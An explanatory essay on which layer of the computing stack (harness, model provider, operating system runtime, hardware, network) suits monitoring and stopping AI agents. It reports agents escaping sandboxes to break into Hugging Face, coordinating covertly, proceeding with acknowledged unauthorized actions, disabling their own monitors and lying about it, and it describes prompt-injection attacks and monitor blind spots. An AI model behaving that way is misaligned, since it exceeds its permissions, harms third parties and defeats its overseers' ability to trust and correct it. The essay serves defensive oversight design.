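# Where in the computing stack to monitor and stop AI agents

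## The four layers, and what overseeing an agent requires

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions with tools, such as running code, sending messages or buying goods. Those actions happen outside the model. A program passes the model's request to a tool, an operating system lets the tool open a file or a connection, chips do the computing, and a network delivers the result to somebody else's machine. At each of these points someone could keep a log, set a limit or install a kill switch, a means of stopping an agent, model or chip from outside. Researchers, companies and governments disagree about which point to rely on most. NVIDIA's *Where Security Fits in an AI Agent Stack* links the question to the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute each reported agents that had gone beyond their intended boundaries.

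Most software agents share a simple design. *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) divides it into a language model that does the reasoning, a framework that executes tools, and a loop that connects the two. The program running the loop gives the model a goal and a list of tools. The model returns a structured request containing the name of a tool and the values to pass to it. The program runs the tool, adds the result to the model's input, and prompts the model for the next step. Since the model only produces requests, other software has to carry them out, and a check can be placed in that software.

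Legal writers sometimes define agents more broadly. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) includes any system that uses AI to choose and take actions towards a goal without a human approving each one. This definition covers drones, robots and any copy that an agent makes of itself. Copies matter for the choice of layer because a control installed on one machine does not transfer with a copy to another.

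### From the harness to the network

The application layer is at the top. Its core is the harness, the program that turns a model into an agent by running the loop and supplying context, tools and memory. The layer also includes the product built on the harness and the model provider's hosted service. Up to three parties run the layer. A developer writes the harness, a business or private user deploys it, and a provider runs the model on its own servers. A provider that hosts the model receives every prompt and generates every tool request. No provider is involved when someone runs their own copy of an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download.

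The next layer down is the operating system. Its core, the kernel, controls which files, processes and connections a program may use. Many deployments add a secure runtime, which holds the agent's credentials and confines the agent to a sandbox, an environment that limits what it can reach. In most companies, the IT and security departments jointly run such machine-level controls, according to *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026). On a home computer, the owner manages them, as far as the operating system's maker allows.

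The hardware layer covers two very different devices, the security processor and the AI chip. A security processor is a small, separate computer with its own memory and software. It sits beside the main processor or on the network card, and it can keep working after an intruder has taken over the main operating system. The AI chip does the model's arithmetic. Manufacturers design both devices, and in a data centre the operator runs them. Controls at this layer tend to be blunt. *Out of Control* (Perrier, 2025) gives thermal management and workload scheduling as examples, both of which affect how much computing is available, regardless of its purpose.

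The network layer is more beside the machine than under it. It consists of the company's gateway, internet providers, hosting firms, and the websites that receive an agent's requests. Ownership changes at almost every hop, and most owners have no contract with the person whose agent sends the traffic.

These layers are roles. NVIDIA notes that one product may fill several roles, while a single deployment may split one role across several services. Other maps are more detailed. Perrier's has ten levels, and *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes six places for a check between the model and the receiving service. Four layers are enough to separate the parties who would hold the controls.

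### Recording, limiting and stopping

People who call for "monitoring" of agents often mean several jobs at once, and a layer that suits one job may be useless for another.

Recording produces evidence after the fact. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) calls this mode purely detective because it supports audits and investigations but cannot satisfy a rule that requires prevention. It is also the only mode available to an organisation that does not control the environment its agent runs in, such as a customer of an outside agent service that supplies logs but no way to intervene.

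Limiting means checking an action before it takes effect, so the check has to be in the action's path and able to hold the action there. How long it can do so depends on the action. *Kairos* (2026), which proposes a monitor on the host machine's input and output, distinguishes changes to stored data from effects on other people. A changed file can wait in a staging area until the monitor accepts or discards it. An e-mail or a payment can't be undone once it is sent, and a log can then only record the damage.

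Stopping sounds like the easy one. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested the approval, cancellation and timeout functions of six widely used open-source agent frameworks, and none of the six delivered everything that these names imply. In a typical failure the agent launches two actions at the same moment. The framework pauses one of them to wait for a human decision, and the other goes through during the pause. Khan spells out what an operator should be able to rely on:

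- between a pause and the human's decision, no action subject to approval takes effect
- a rejected action never happens
- resuming a run does not repeat an action already done
- once the operator has seen a cancellation or a timeout, nothing further takes effect

All of that concerns one run of one agent. Cutting power to a chip or withdrawing a model from service is much less targeted, and also ends the legitimate work of everyone else who depends on that chip or model. But neither requires understanding the agent, so hardware can be a serious candidate for stopping agents even though it is a poor one for recording what they do.

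### The reference monitor

In the early 1970s the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) presented an expert panel's conclusions on the problem. The panel assumed a malicious user who had legitimate access and could write and run arbitrary programs on the machine. An agent working inside a company's systems is in much the same position.

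Anderson's remedy is the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, devices or other programs against a list of what its user may do. The list is in effect a table with a row for each user or program, a column for each file or device, and permissions such as "read" or "write" in the cells. The mechanism must resist tampering. It must run on every access, which security engineers call complete mediation. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know whether it meets the other two conditions.

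The report applied these conditions to a system of its day, the HIS 635 computer with the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each program to its own area of memory, but this check did not always run. The hardware suspended it whenever the operating system acted on the program's behalf, which included all input and output. Even if the operating system itself counted as the monitor, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to verify.

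Applied to agents, the three conditions favour putting the check lower in the stack. A rule is weakest in the prompt, because it reaches the model in the same stream as the untrusted text it should govern, and *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) concludes that the monitor has to sit outside the model. A check in the harness meets that requirement, but according to *ActPlane* (2026) it covers only the requests that pass through the harness. A running tool can start another program, and the harness receives no request for what that program does. *AgentKernel* (2026) compares the harness to a software library, which programs choose to call, and contrasts it with a kernel, which they cannot avoid. NVIDIA takes the same view ("Above proposes; below decides") and adds that a layer designed to be modified cannot guard against its own modification. NVIDIA makes a secure runtime, so it has an interest in that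 conclusion, but the reasoning is Anderson's.

The case for putting the monitor low in the stack has two weaknesses. First, a present-day Linux kernel has tens of millions of lines of code, so it fails the size test by a much wider margin than GCOS III did. This is one reason some people want to go lower still, to a separate processor. Second, a reference monitor enforces whatever rule someone gives it. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) applies this point to agents, arguing that the concept settles where the power to enforce should sit but leaves open which approvals or evidence an action should need.

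### The end-to-end argument

The reason for going the other way comes from network design. *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (Saltzer, Reed and Clark, 1984) argues that some functions need knowledge that only the application has, so only the application, at the end points of the communication, can perform them completely and correctly. A lower layer can offer only a partial version, which may save time.

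Their main example is copying a file from one computer to another. Even if the network checks every packet for errors, the file can still be corrupted on the disk, while a program copies it between areas of memory, or when a machine crashes halfway. So the receiving program must read the finished copy back from its disk, compute a checksum (a short number that changes if the data change) and send it back to be compared with the original's checksum. With that check in place, a more reliable network only reduces how often the transfer has to start again.

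MIT learned this from a fault in one of its networks. The network checked packets on each hop between gateways, so programmers assumed the transmission was safe. But the checks didn't cover data while a gateway copied it internally, and one faulty gateway was swapping a pair of bytes about once in every million as it did so. The swaps corrupted the source files of an operating system, and the files' owners ended up comparing them by hand with old printouts.

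The most important functions in overseeing an agent depend on facts that exist at the top of the stack, namely the task, the instructions and the purpose. An overseer needs these facts to judge whether an order is too expensive, an e-mail gives away a secret, or a deletion is what the user wanted. This is a reason to put those functions in the harness.

But the argument tacitly assumes that the end programs serve the user, as both do in the file transfer. An agent under someone else's influence does not. *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem* (Tran, Dhesi and colleagues, 2026) accepts the 1984 test but reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that the agent is the relevant end point, and that the control belongs in the network because an agent open to manipulation cannot reliably block its own leaks. Saltzer and colleagues had allowed for this. They called their argument "not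 an absolute rule", warned that end points must be identified with care, and accepted that a network might encrypt all traffic automatically to keep a misbehaving program from giving information away. Moors, in *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"*, later made trust an explicit criterion for where a function should go.

Tran and colleagues are right that the constrained party should not also be the enforcer. But they acknowledge that plain network enforcement can only keep an agent away from unapproved destinations, and cannot stop it from disclosing too much to an approved one. Their design therefore adds a component that evaluates context, using policies that people in the organisation have written. The two principles conflict less than they seem to, because a rule can be interpreted in one place and enforced in another. The difficulty is getting the knowledge needed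 to apply the rule to the place where it is enforced.

### The semantic gap

Engineers call that difficulty the semantic gap, which is the difference between the raw events visible at a low layer and what those events mean. Earlier work on virtual machines used the same term, because a monitor beneath an operating system handles disk blocks and has to work out which files they belong to. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) gives the example of a web browser. A kernel can restrict which folders the browser writes to, but only the browser can decide which cookies to send to which website.

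Zheng and colleagues describe the gap for agents. Suppose a coding agent, asked to tidy up some software, reads a web page with hidden instructions and plants a security hole instead. A monitor in the application records that a tool called "execute script" ran successfully, and one in the operating system records that a command shell wrote to a file. Both records are accurate, but neither shows that anything is wrong.

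Surapani and colleagues found the same trade-off across all six of their placements. A check nearer the model has more context but less power to enforce than one nearer the resource. In the case they trace through the stack, a user asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one calendar invitation contains a hidden request to e-mail the user's salary details to an outside address. A gateway in front of the e-mail service receives a valid credential and an external recipient. Without further information, it must either block all mail to outside addresses or let this message through.

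Some of the missing context can be passed down to the lower layers. AgentSight, a system by Zheng and colleagues, uses small probes in the kernel to read the agent's exchanges with its model at the point where the software encrypts and decrypts them. An ordinary program outside the kernel then links these exchanges to later system events by process ancestry, timing and matching file names or commands. In one test, a hidden prompt led an agent to send a system's password file to a collection server. AgentSight reduced the 521 events it had recorded to 37, and a second language model judged from these that the agent's actions did not fit its stated task. AgentSight slowed three programming tasks by an average of 2.9 per cent. *AgentLoupe* (2026) goes further by attaching a label to each prompt inside the kernel. The label then follows the files and processes that the agent touches.

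A language model that judges events fails Anderson's third condition, because it is far too large to test completely. It also has to read text that the agent can influence, which *Ring-0 by Default* identifies as a weakness of any model used as a monitor. The more a low layer interprets the meaning of events, the more it shares the high layer's weaknesses.

### A purchasing agent with a 500-euro limit

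A small company, for example, has an agent that restocks its office. The owner approves one supplier and sets a limit of 500 euros per order. The harness runs on a company computer and the model on a provider's servers. The agent mistakes a pallet for a box and orders 5,000 euros' worth of paper. The order comes from the right agent, uses the right login and goes to the approved supplier, so only the amount breaks the owner's rules.

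| Place | What is visible there | Could it tell that the order breaks the rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | The owner's instruction, the limit, and a request with supplier, quantity and price | Yes, by comparing two numbers |
| Model provider | The prompt and the order request that the model wrote | Yes, if the limit is in the prompt |
| Operating system | A permitted program sending encrypted data to a permitted address | No, unless it reads the data before encryption and also has the limit |
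| Security processor | The state of the machine's software, and encrypted packets leaving it | No |
| AI chip | Arithmetic on large arrays of numbers, often for many customers at once | No |
| Company gateway | The supplier's address, the time and the volume of data | Only if it decrypts the traffic and has the limit |
| Supplier's website | The complete order, including the 5,000 euros | No, because the owner never told the supplier about the limit |

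The harness is clearly the best layer for this case, provided certain conditions hold. The limit has to be written in code, since the model may not follow an instruction in the prompt. The order has to go through the purchasing tool; if the agent writes a short script that fills in the supplier's web form, the comparison never runs. The amount also has to reach the check intact. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026), which examines applying a single policy at several points, warns that an argument may go missing or a number may change on the way. Even then, a per-order limit doesn't cap total spending, so ten orders of 500 euros can all pass. Of the seven requirements that Surapani and colleagues set for agent authorisation, existing mechanisms were worst at limiting the combined effect of actions.

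*Authority-Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (2026) observes that a conventional reference monitor often decides whether a program may use a given resource, whereas a financial agent needs a decision on a specific transaction. In the lower layers, the kernel and the gateway let the order through because their rules allow the agent to use the supplier's ordering page. Either could check the order itself if it were given the amount and the spending limit. NVIDIA lists spending limits among the controls that a runtime should apply to agents connected to approved services. A gateway can decrypt traffic between sender and receiver, a practice called TLS termination, and read the price on the order form. Each of these steps moves knowledge of the application, along with the owner's private information, into a lower layer.

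A simpler remedy is to limit the payment. If the company pays with a card that has a 500-euro ceiling, the bank refuses the charge without needing to know anything about the agent or what it ordered. Surapani and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an agent finds a flight for 847 dollars under a cap of 1,500, and note that today's access tokens can already carry a limit on the amount. But they found no standard way to tell the payment service that this agent's authority covers only this flight. The card limit also fails if the supplier sends an invoice instead of charging the card.

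The ranking reverses if a hidden instruction on a web page leads the agent to disable the harness's price check and then order from an unapproved shop. The harness is now useless, but the kernel or the gateway, which has no more information than before, blocks the connection because the shop's address is not on its list. If the agent has also taken control of the operating system, the security processor may be the only thing on that machine that can still cut it off.

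### Where the positions part

How people rank the layers therefore depends on which failure they fear. They disagree most about reach. The owner's 500-euro check covers one company's agent, but it can't stop a stranger from downloading an open-weight model and writing a new harness for it. The stranger still needs chips and usually a network. Advocates of the lower layers tend to be thinking of the stranger, while advocates of the harness are mostly thinking of the company.

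They also differ over how much understanding oversight needs. Keeping agents to their users' intentions requires knowing what each action means, while reliably halting a runaway system may require almost no understanding. The more oversight has to understand, the harder it is to protect from tampering, for the reasons Anderson gave. That protection may also not cover everyone who could tamper, since a runtime that resists the agent may offer no resistance to the company that administers it.

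The key holder is the person or body able to operate the monitoring system or the kill switch. In the purchasing example, this is the owner, who can raise the limit or switch off the agent and is responsible for the bill. If a model provider, a chip manufacturer, an internet provider or a government holds the same powers, they extend to the agents of people who never agreed to them. Blycha and colleagues point out that a limit written by the deploying organisation alone can fix which resources an agent reaches but does not settle whose authority it acts under. A gateway that can read a 5,000-euro order can also read every other order, and whoever runs the gateway decides what to do with them.

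## The case for the application and the model provider

The harness in the purchasing example could catch the 5,000-euro order because it could read both the order and the limit. More generally, supporters of the application layer point out that an overseer at the top of the stack can read the instruction, the tool request and the result. A provider that hosts the model can also read its chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they act.

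OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found that monitoring a model's reasoning worked far better than monitoring its actions and final outputs alone. Models that reasoned longer were also easier to monitor.

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models when their agents escaped from their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reproduces some of the agents' reasoning. One agent wrote that it was attacking an outside company with a leaked login, called this "arguably unauthorized", and carried on for the sake of its goal. A network gateway that did not decrypt the traffic would have recorded a connection to a well-known website.

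### From one tool call to a whole account

The harness can log each tool request with its task and result, and use rules to determine whether to run the request, refuse it, or hold it until a person decides. The owner of the purchasing agent might let it search catalogues freely, ask to approve any order above 200 euros, and forbid changes to the payment details.

Checking requests one at a time misses harm that builds up over many steps. OpenAI has built a monitor that reads the whole course of a task for signs that the model is getting round a user's constraint. It can pause the session and alert the user. In the same work, OpenAI found that its models had been worse at retaining their instructions in long tasks until it trained them to do better, which is a reason not to rely on the prompt alone.

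The provider has a wider view because it runs the model for many agents at once. In the July incident, agents that were supposed to work separately had turned a service for installing software into a message board, where they swapped discoveries and divided up the work. By comparing records across runs, OpenAI found that 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board came from a group of 198 that none of its models had ever solved. Nobody could have found that pattern in one agent's log. A provider could in principle compare its customers' accounts in the same way and notice agents in several of them using the same stolen password.

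Stopping can also be quite precise at this layer. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft with which an operator can halt a single request, a session, an agent or, in an emergency, a company's entire account. The product then blocks the credentials that the agent needs. An agent without credentials may go on reasoning, but it can no longer log in to the services it was using.### OpenAI's two half-hours

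OpenAI described its new monitoring in two posts in August 2026, and repeated the main points in a letter to members of Congress on 2 September. The fuller account of the mechanism is in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The system works in four steps:

1. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, that it produces.
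2. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the tool actions, the available reasoning and the full sequence of events for unauthorised access, data theft, destruction and attempts to defeat safeguards.
3. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system surfacing the activity. If the agent has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams.
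4. If those teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

Up to an hour may pass between the first sign of trouble and the decision to pause, even when everything goes to plan. Goryachev (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes*, adds that the second half-hour is for verifying the alert, and that OpenAI has not said how long it takes to get from the first alert to a stopped agent. The default is sensible, though, because staff who are still unsure when the time runs out have to pause the work.

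People make that decision for now, but OpenAI's stated end goal is "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", as the top tier of a graded set of responses. OpenAI has set no date for reaching it.

An hour's delay is clearly too long to stop a single action. In July, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. But the intrusion as a whole took days, and an hour is much shorter than the eight days OpenAI's security monitoring took to raise an alert. The agents shared working Hugging Face logins on 10 July and were running commands on its servers on 11 July. The alert came on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the break-in.

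Much of that delay occurred because the monitors that read reasoning were not running on these tests. OpenAI calculates that its present system would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. The estimate deserves some caution, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight about this incident, and the next one may look different. A page would also not have been enough by itself. An internal team had noticed message-board activity and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the board or its significance. OpenAI is now writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern and who can stop a run.

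The monitoring takes a lot of computing power, roughly 20 per cent of what the monitored work uses. OpenAI requires it for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all tests in which a model at least as capable as its GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. The requirement extends to all tool use by the stronger Astra models.

Customers who build agents on OpenAI's models get less certain protection. It depends on how their software calls the model, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Misalignment monitoring*. OpenAI monitors requests made through its Responses interface, but it can block further steps automatically only if the software uses one of three mechanisms that let OpenAI recognise a continuing conversation. Otherwise, it can only send an alert. The system does not cover requests made through the Chat Completions interface, although other safety checks apply there.

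The customer monitoring also runs alongside the agent and not in its path, so an action may be complete before the monitor identifies a problem. OpenAI warns that stopping a request does not undo earlier actions. The monitor can record what the agent does and stop it, but limits on the agent's actions still have to be enforced in the customer's own harness, where OpenAI tells customers to keep human approval for consequential actions.

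### How much the monitors catch

Anthropic tested its own monitor on 40 simulated attacks in ten trials. According to Axios, the monitor missed 20 of the attacks in every trial, caught eight every time, and caught the other twelve only some of the time. Anthropic published the figures in a report on Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken, and it designed the attacks for the test. Even so, the detection rate is far too low for a last line of defence.

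The reasoning may also stop being readable. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) cites research, some of it by Anthropic, in which a model's chain of thought did not always match its motives. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the company knew of this risk and had designed its training to make models less likely to learn to lie in their reasoning.

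Then OpenAI released Astra. Semafor's *Astra kicks off AI monitoring debate* (2026) reported that the model appears to write out less of its reasoning. The blog post *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that monitoring the chain of thought works substantially less well on Astra than on Sol, because Astra can do more without writing any reasoning down and has more control over what it writes. The post quotes Pachocki as saying that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing".

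This is probably the most serious problem for the application layer, since readable reasoning was its biggest advantage. But the harness would still hold the task, the limit and the tool request in plain text, which was all that was needed in the purchasing example. The provider would also still have detectors that inspect the model's internal activity, which do not depend on what the model writes. How well those detectors would work alone is an open question.

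### What the EU AI Act asks for

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, puts much of its oversight at this layer. Four of its articles matter here, and all four concern only systems that the Act classes as high-risk:

- Article 12 requires that the system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how it is working.
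- Article 14 requires a design that people can oversee effectively. They must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to their own tendency to over-trust it, override its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.
- Article 19 obliges the system's provider to keep the logs under its control for at least six months.
- Article 26 obliges the deployer, the organisation using the system, to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it. The deployer must also monitor the system, suspend its use if it may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, and keep the logs under its own control for at least six months.

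"Provider" in these articles means whoever puts the system on the market under its own name. For an agent, that will often be the company that makes the harness rather than the one that makes the model.

None of these duties applies yet. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that the EU has delayed the high-risk obligations to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The earlier date is for the sensitive uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and the later one is for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law.

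Even then, the duties will not apply to many agents. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk. Classification depends on the intended use, such as education or the administration of justice, not on how independently the system acts. The four articles would normally cover an agent that screens job applicants but not the purchasing agent, regardless of how much money it could spend.

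Where the articles do apply, they fit agents awkwardly. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act is implicitly designed for systems with clear boundaries when they go into use, fairly stable risks and a clear role for each party. An agent may combine one company's harness, another's model and the tools of several more, and each company holds part of the record. Under Articles 19 and 26, the provider and the deployer only have to keep the logs that they each control, and neither article requires anyone to combine them.

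Gardhouse and colleagues find the Act's approach to oversight, set out in Article 14, ill-suited to systems meant to run largely without people. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) explain that to intervene, an overseer needs enough understanding to recognise that something is wrong and enough control to change it. If the overseer lacks either, the organisation has made them responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. An employee who has to approve several hundred tool requests a day is probably in that position.

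Gaube and colleagues offer a way to make better use of the logs. They separate the person who corrects single outputs as they appear from the developers who look for patterns over time and redesign the system, and from the compliance officers who enforce rules and contracts. Agents may be too fast for anyone to correct them output by output, but developers and compliance officers can work from a good log at human speed.

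### Identifying the agent to others

A log is of little use to an outsider who cannot tell whose agent did the damage. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2024) addresses this problem and proposes three measures. Agent identifiers would let people and services know that they are dealing with an agent, and which one. They could also carry other information, such as details of the underlying model. Real-time monitoring would flag problematic behaviour as it happens and in some cases block it. Activity logs would preserve selected inputs and outputs for later investigation.

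The measures are more useful together. Suppose the supplier in the purchasing example receives forty orders in an hour. The supplier could trace the agent using an identifier attached to the orders, and the agent's owner could use the log to find out what had gone wrong. A monitor might have stopped the agent after the fifth order.

More detailed identifiers and logs also reveal more about the user. Chan and colleagues discuss this loss of privacy and the risk of concentrating power in the companies that collect the information. Their scheme is easiest to apply where a few companies run the agents. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own machine can leave out all three measures, unless the services or computing companies they depend on require them.

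### Agents that edit their own monitors

Developers build harnesses for customers to adapt, so a guarantee that depends on the harness is weak. NVIDIA argued on principle that a modifiable layer cannot guard against its own modification, and two cases at OpenAI have since supported that argument in practice.

ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that on 3 October, an agent working on a repair switched off automatic alerts to OpenAI's security team. It had earlier been told not to send messages while searching the company's chat history, and it took this as a reason to suppress the alerts too. On 6 October, OpenAI discovered that another agent, assigned to migrate a program, had removed the program's link to the monitor to make the result match a reference version. That agent then falsely told the user that it had not removed the monitor. Both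 agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards, and both read routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them. OpenAI thinks this may be a "benign" excess of persistence but has no satisfying explanation.

Defenders of the application layer can answer that it matters whose machine the monitor runs on. A customer, or a customer's agent, can rewrite the harness on the customer's computer, but the rewritten harness must still send its prompts to the provider, which can monitor them on its own servers. This is a good answer for customers' agents, but it works less well for agents inside the provider, because they may be working on the software that contains the monitoring.

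A harness can also make failures much rarer without preventing them all. After the July incident, OpenAI measured how readily a model would compromise infrastructure during the same hacking test. The tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the harness and system prompt of the public ChatGPT product, neither of which OpenAI had used in the original test. Few safety measures reduce failures that much, but a company that runs very large numbers of agents will still see some. Anyone who needs certainty about a particular action has to enforce the rule outside the agent's process.

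### Work that has already left

An agent may hand parts of its task to other agents, give them credentials and start programs that keep running. Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don't Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* warns that "killing the parent does not recall the children" and criticises risk-management guidelines from the University of California, Berkeley, for treating shutdown as if there were only one entity to stop.

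In the July incident, for example, one agent complained on the message board that another agent's programs were still running on many Hugging Face machines despite requests to pause, and were blocking its work. Because those programs were on another company's computers, stopping the model that had started them would not necessarily have stopped them.

The Stanford piece recommends acting earlier, by having a person approve sensitive actions before they happen and by capping frequency, spending and scope to keep an agent from starting too much at once. After a stop, the operator would isolate the agent and reverse its changes, while further controls would keep compromised instructions from spreading between agents. The piece promotes a catalogue of 48 such controls and reports no tests of them. It also overstates its case in arguing that agents do not work in separate steps at which a check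 could intervene, since the harness receives each tool request separately and can hold any of them. However, a check does come too late if it waits for a threshold, such as a certain number of calls, as in the Berkeley guidelines.

A provider has one advantage here: suspending the whole account stops all the sub-agents that run on its model together, because each needs the model for its next step. Stopping one conversation may leave some running, because a sub-agent can have a conversation of its own. Suspending the account doesn't stop sub-agents that run on another company's model, or ordinary scripts that need no model. For those, the owner needs a record of what the agent started and which credentials it passed on. The best place to make that record is the harness, at the moment of delegation.

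### The provider as judge and reader

A company that monitors its own model has reasons to find few problems and to keep quiet about the ones it finds. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is evidence both for and against this concern.

In its favour, OpenAI published a technical report on the July incident, and METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, published an independent investigation of the models' behaviour. OpenAI also stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold, which set back its research considerably.

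Outsiders still could not check the essentials. *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI declined to give Congress the logs of the breach. Greg Casar, one of the two representatives who led the inquiry, complained that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had been as transparent as members had asked (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026). In a follow-up letter, he listed the missing information, including what happened to the credentials and data that the models took. Calcalist cites a Reuters report about a different incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI agents took over a German wiki. OpenAI officials had known about it for weeks before it became public and had not disclosed it.

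The remedy here is to give outsiders access to the provider's logs. Moving the monitor to another layer would not help much, because the best evidence of what the agents intended would still be on the provider's servers.

The privacy problem is harder to fix. A company whose agent handles contracts or medical records already sends that text to the provider, since the model cannot work without it. With monitoring, the provider's software also examines the text for signs of misconduct and may raise an alert. Customers can have alerts sent to their own systems as well. They can avoid the provider's scrutiny by running an open-weight model themselves, but they then lose the protection its monitoring offers.

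Customers also have little say once the provider acts. OpenAI offers no general way to resume a conversation that its monitoring has stopped, even if the alert was mistaken. Goryachev notes that a company using someone else's model can shut down only its own integration, by revoking the agent's credentials and taking it offline. The provider makes decisions about the model itself, though a bill in the US Congress called the AI Kill Switch Act would let the government share in them.

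## The case for the operating system and the runtime

An operating system already enforces rules from outside the programs it constrains, whereas a harness that an agent can rewrite can't guarantee that its rules will hold. A word processor can't open another user's files, however its developers wrote it, because it has to go through the kernel, which can deny the request. Supporters of this layer want the operating system to constrain agents in the same way.

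NVIDIA distinguishes behavioural controls (prompts, model safeguards and harness logic), which influence what an agent tries to do, from infrastructure controls (such as permissions and isolation), which determine what it can do. Infrastructure controls sit below the agent and allow or block whatever it proposes, without having to predict the model's behaviour. Given the same policy and machine state, they produce the same result every time.

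NVIDIA derives several rules from this. The runtime has to be in place when the agent starts, because an agent could decline to use a control that it has to call like a tool. A warning sign, such as unusual activity, may reduce an agent's permissions but never increase them. Sub-agents run in their own sandboxes, with a fixed upper limit on their permissions.

The layer can also stop an attack without recognising it. Red Hat, a software company that plans to include NVIDIA's runtime in its products, cites a scan of the marketplace for add-on skills for OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The scan found 314 malicious skills from a single publisher. They contained a plain-language sentence telling the agent to send sensitive data to an outside server, and no harmful code that a virus scanner could match. A runtime with a list of permitted destinations would block that connection without having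 to interpret the sentence.

### One action through OpenShell

NVIDIA's runtime, OpenShell, is open source. Suppose a coding agent has to fix a program and post the result to GitHub, a service that hosts software projects. NVIDIA's *Architecture* describes what happens from launch onwards.

A management program called the gateway first sets up a sandbox for the agent and a supervisor outside the sandbox that makes the decisions. A network barrier lets the sandbox communicate only with the supervisor. On the container system Docker, for example, the sandbox has no networking, only a private channel to the supervisor. The agent cannot start until the supervisor has confirmed that the barrier is in place.

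Next, Landlock, a security feature of the Linux kernel, restricts which files a program can open. By default, the agent can read the system folders and write to its working folder and a temporary one. It can't open anything else unless the operator lists it. According to Red Hat, even a program with administrator rights inside the sandbox can't loosen these limits once they apply. If the agent follows a hidden instruction to print the user's private login key, the kernel returns an error.

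A second Linux feature, seccomp, filters system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the kernel. OpenShell uses it to block calls that could help a program escape, such as those that inspect another program's memory or attach a new file system. Every program the agent starts inherits both sets of limits, even one that a harness check would miss.

When the agent tries to send its repair to GitHub, the sandbox intercepts the connection. It identifies the program making the connection from the system's process records, so the agent can't pass one program off as another. The supervisor then checks the program, destination and port against its policy, and refuses any combination the policy doesn't list. If the connection is allowed, the supervisor opens it and relays the traffic. By default it also decrypts web traffic. NVIDIA's *OpenShell* explains that this lets an operator allow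 reads through a service's interface while blocking writes.

GitHub also requires a login credential. The agent has only a placeholder, which the supervisor replaces with the real credential when the request goes to an approved destination. A hijacked agent could still misuse GitHub during the session, but it couldn't copy the credential and give it to someone else.

NVIDIA promises a full record of every decision to allow or deny an action. If an agent tries to reach a destination that the policy doesn't list, the request appears on the operator's screen, and the operator can approve it. The approval lasts as long as the sandbox does. An agent can also propose a change to its own network rules. A policy prover uses formal logic to check whether the change would add risky access, such as a new destination that receives credentials. If it would, a person decides whether to allow it. Proving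 that a rule stays within the operator's limits doesn't establish that those limits are sensible.

If the supervisor disconnects, OpenShell's sandbox freezes the agent. If the supervisor doesn't reconnect within a short time, the runtime terminates the agent. This improves on the arrangement at OpenAI in October, where an agent removed a program's link to its monitor and kept working.

### What the runtime guarantees

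If the policy is correct and the kernel has no flaw that the agent can exploit, no program in the sandbox can open a file or reach a destination that the policy doesn't list. Unlike restrictions set in a prompt or harness, this limit holds even if the model is hostile and the harness is compromised.

NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance* warns that every permitted destination is a potential path for leaking data, because the agent can send its files or conversation history there. For example, a coding agent with write access to GitHub can publish a secret on GitHub. NVIDIA therefore overstates OpenShell's protection when it says in one announcement that an agent in OpenShell cannot "leak credentials or private data, even if compromised".

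A permitted connection can carry a forbidden order in the same way. OpenShell's rules for ordinary web requests check the method, such as "read" or "submit", and the page's address. The purchasing agent's 5,000-euro order would differ from a permitted one only in the body of the request, so these rules would let it through. The message board in OpenAI's July incident also required only permitted connections.

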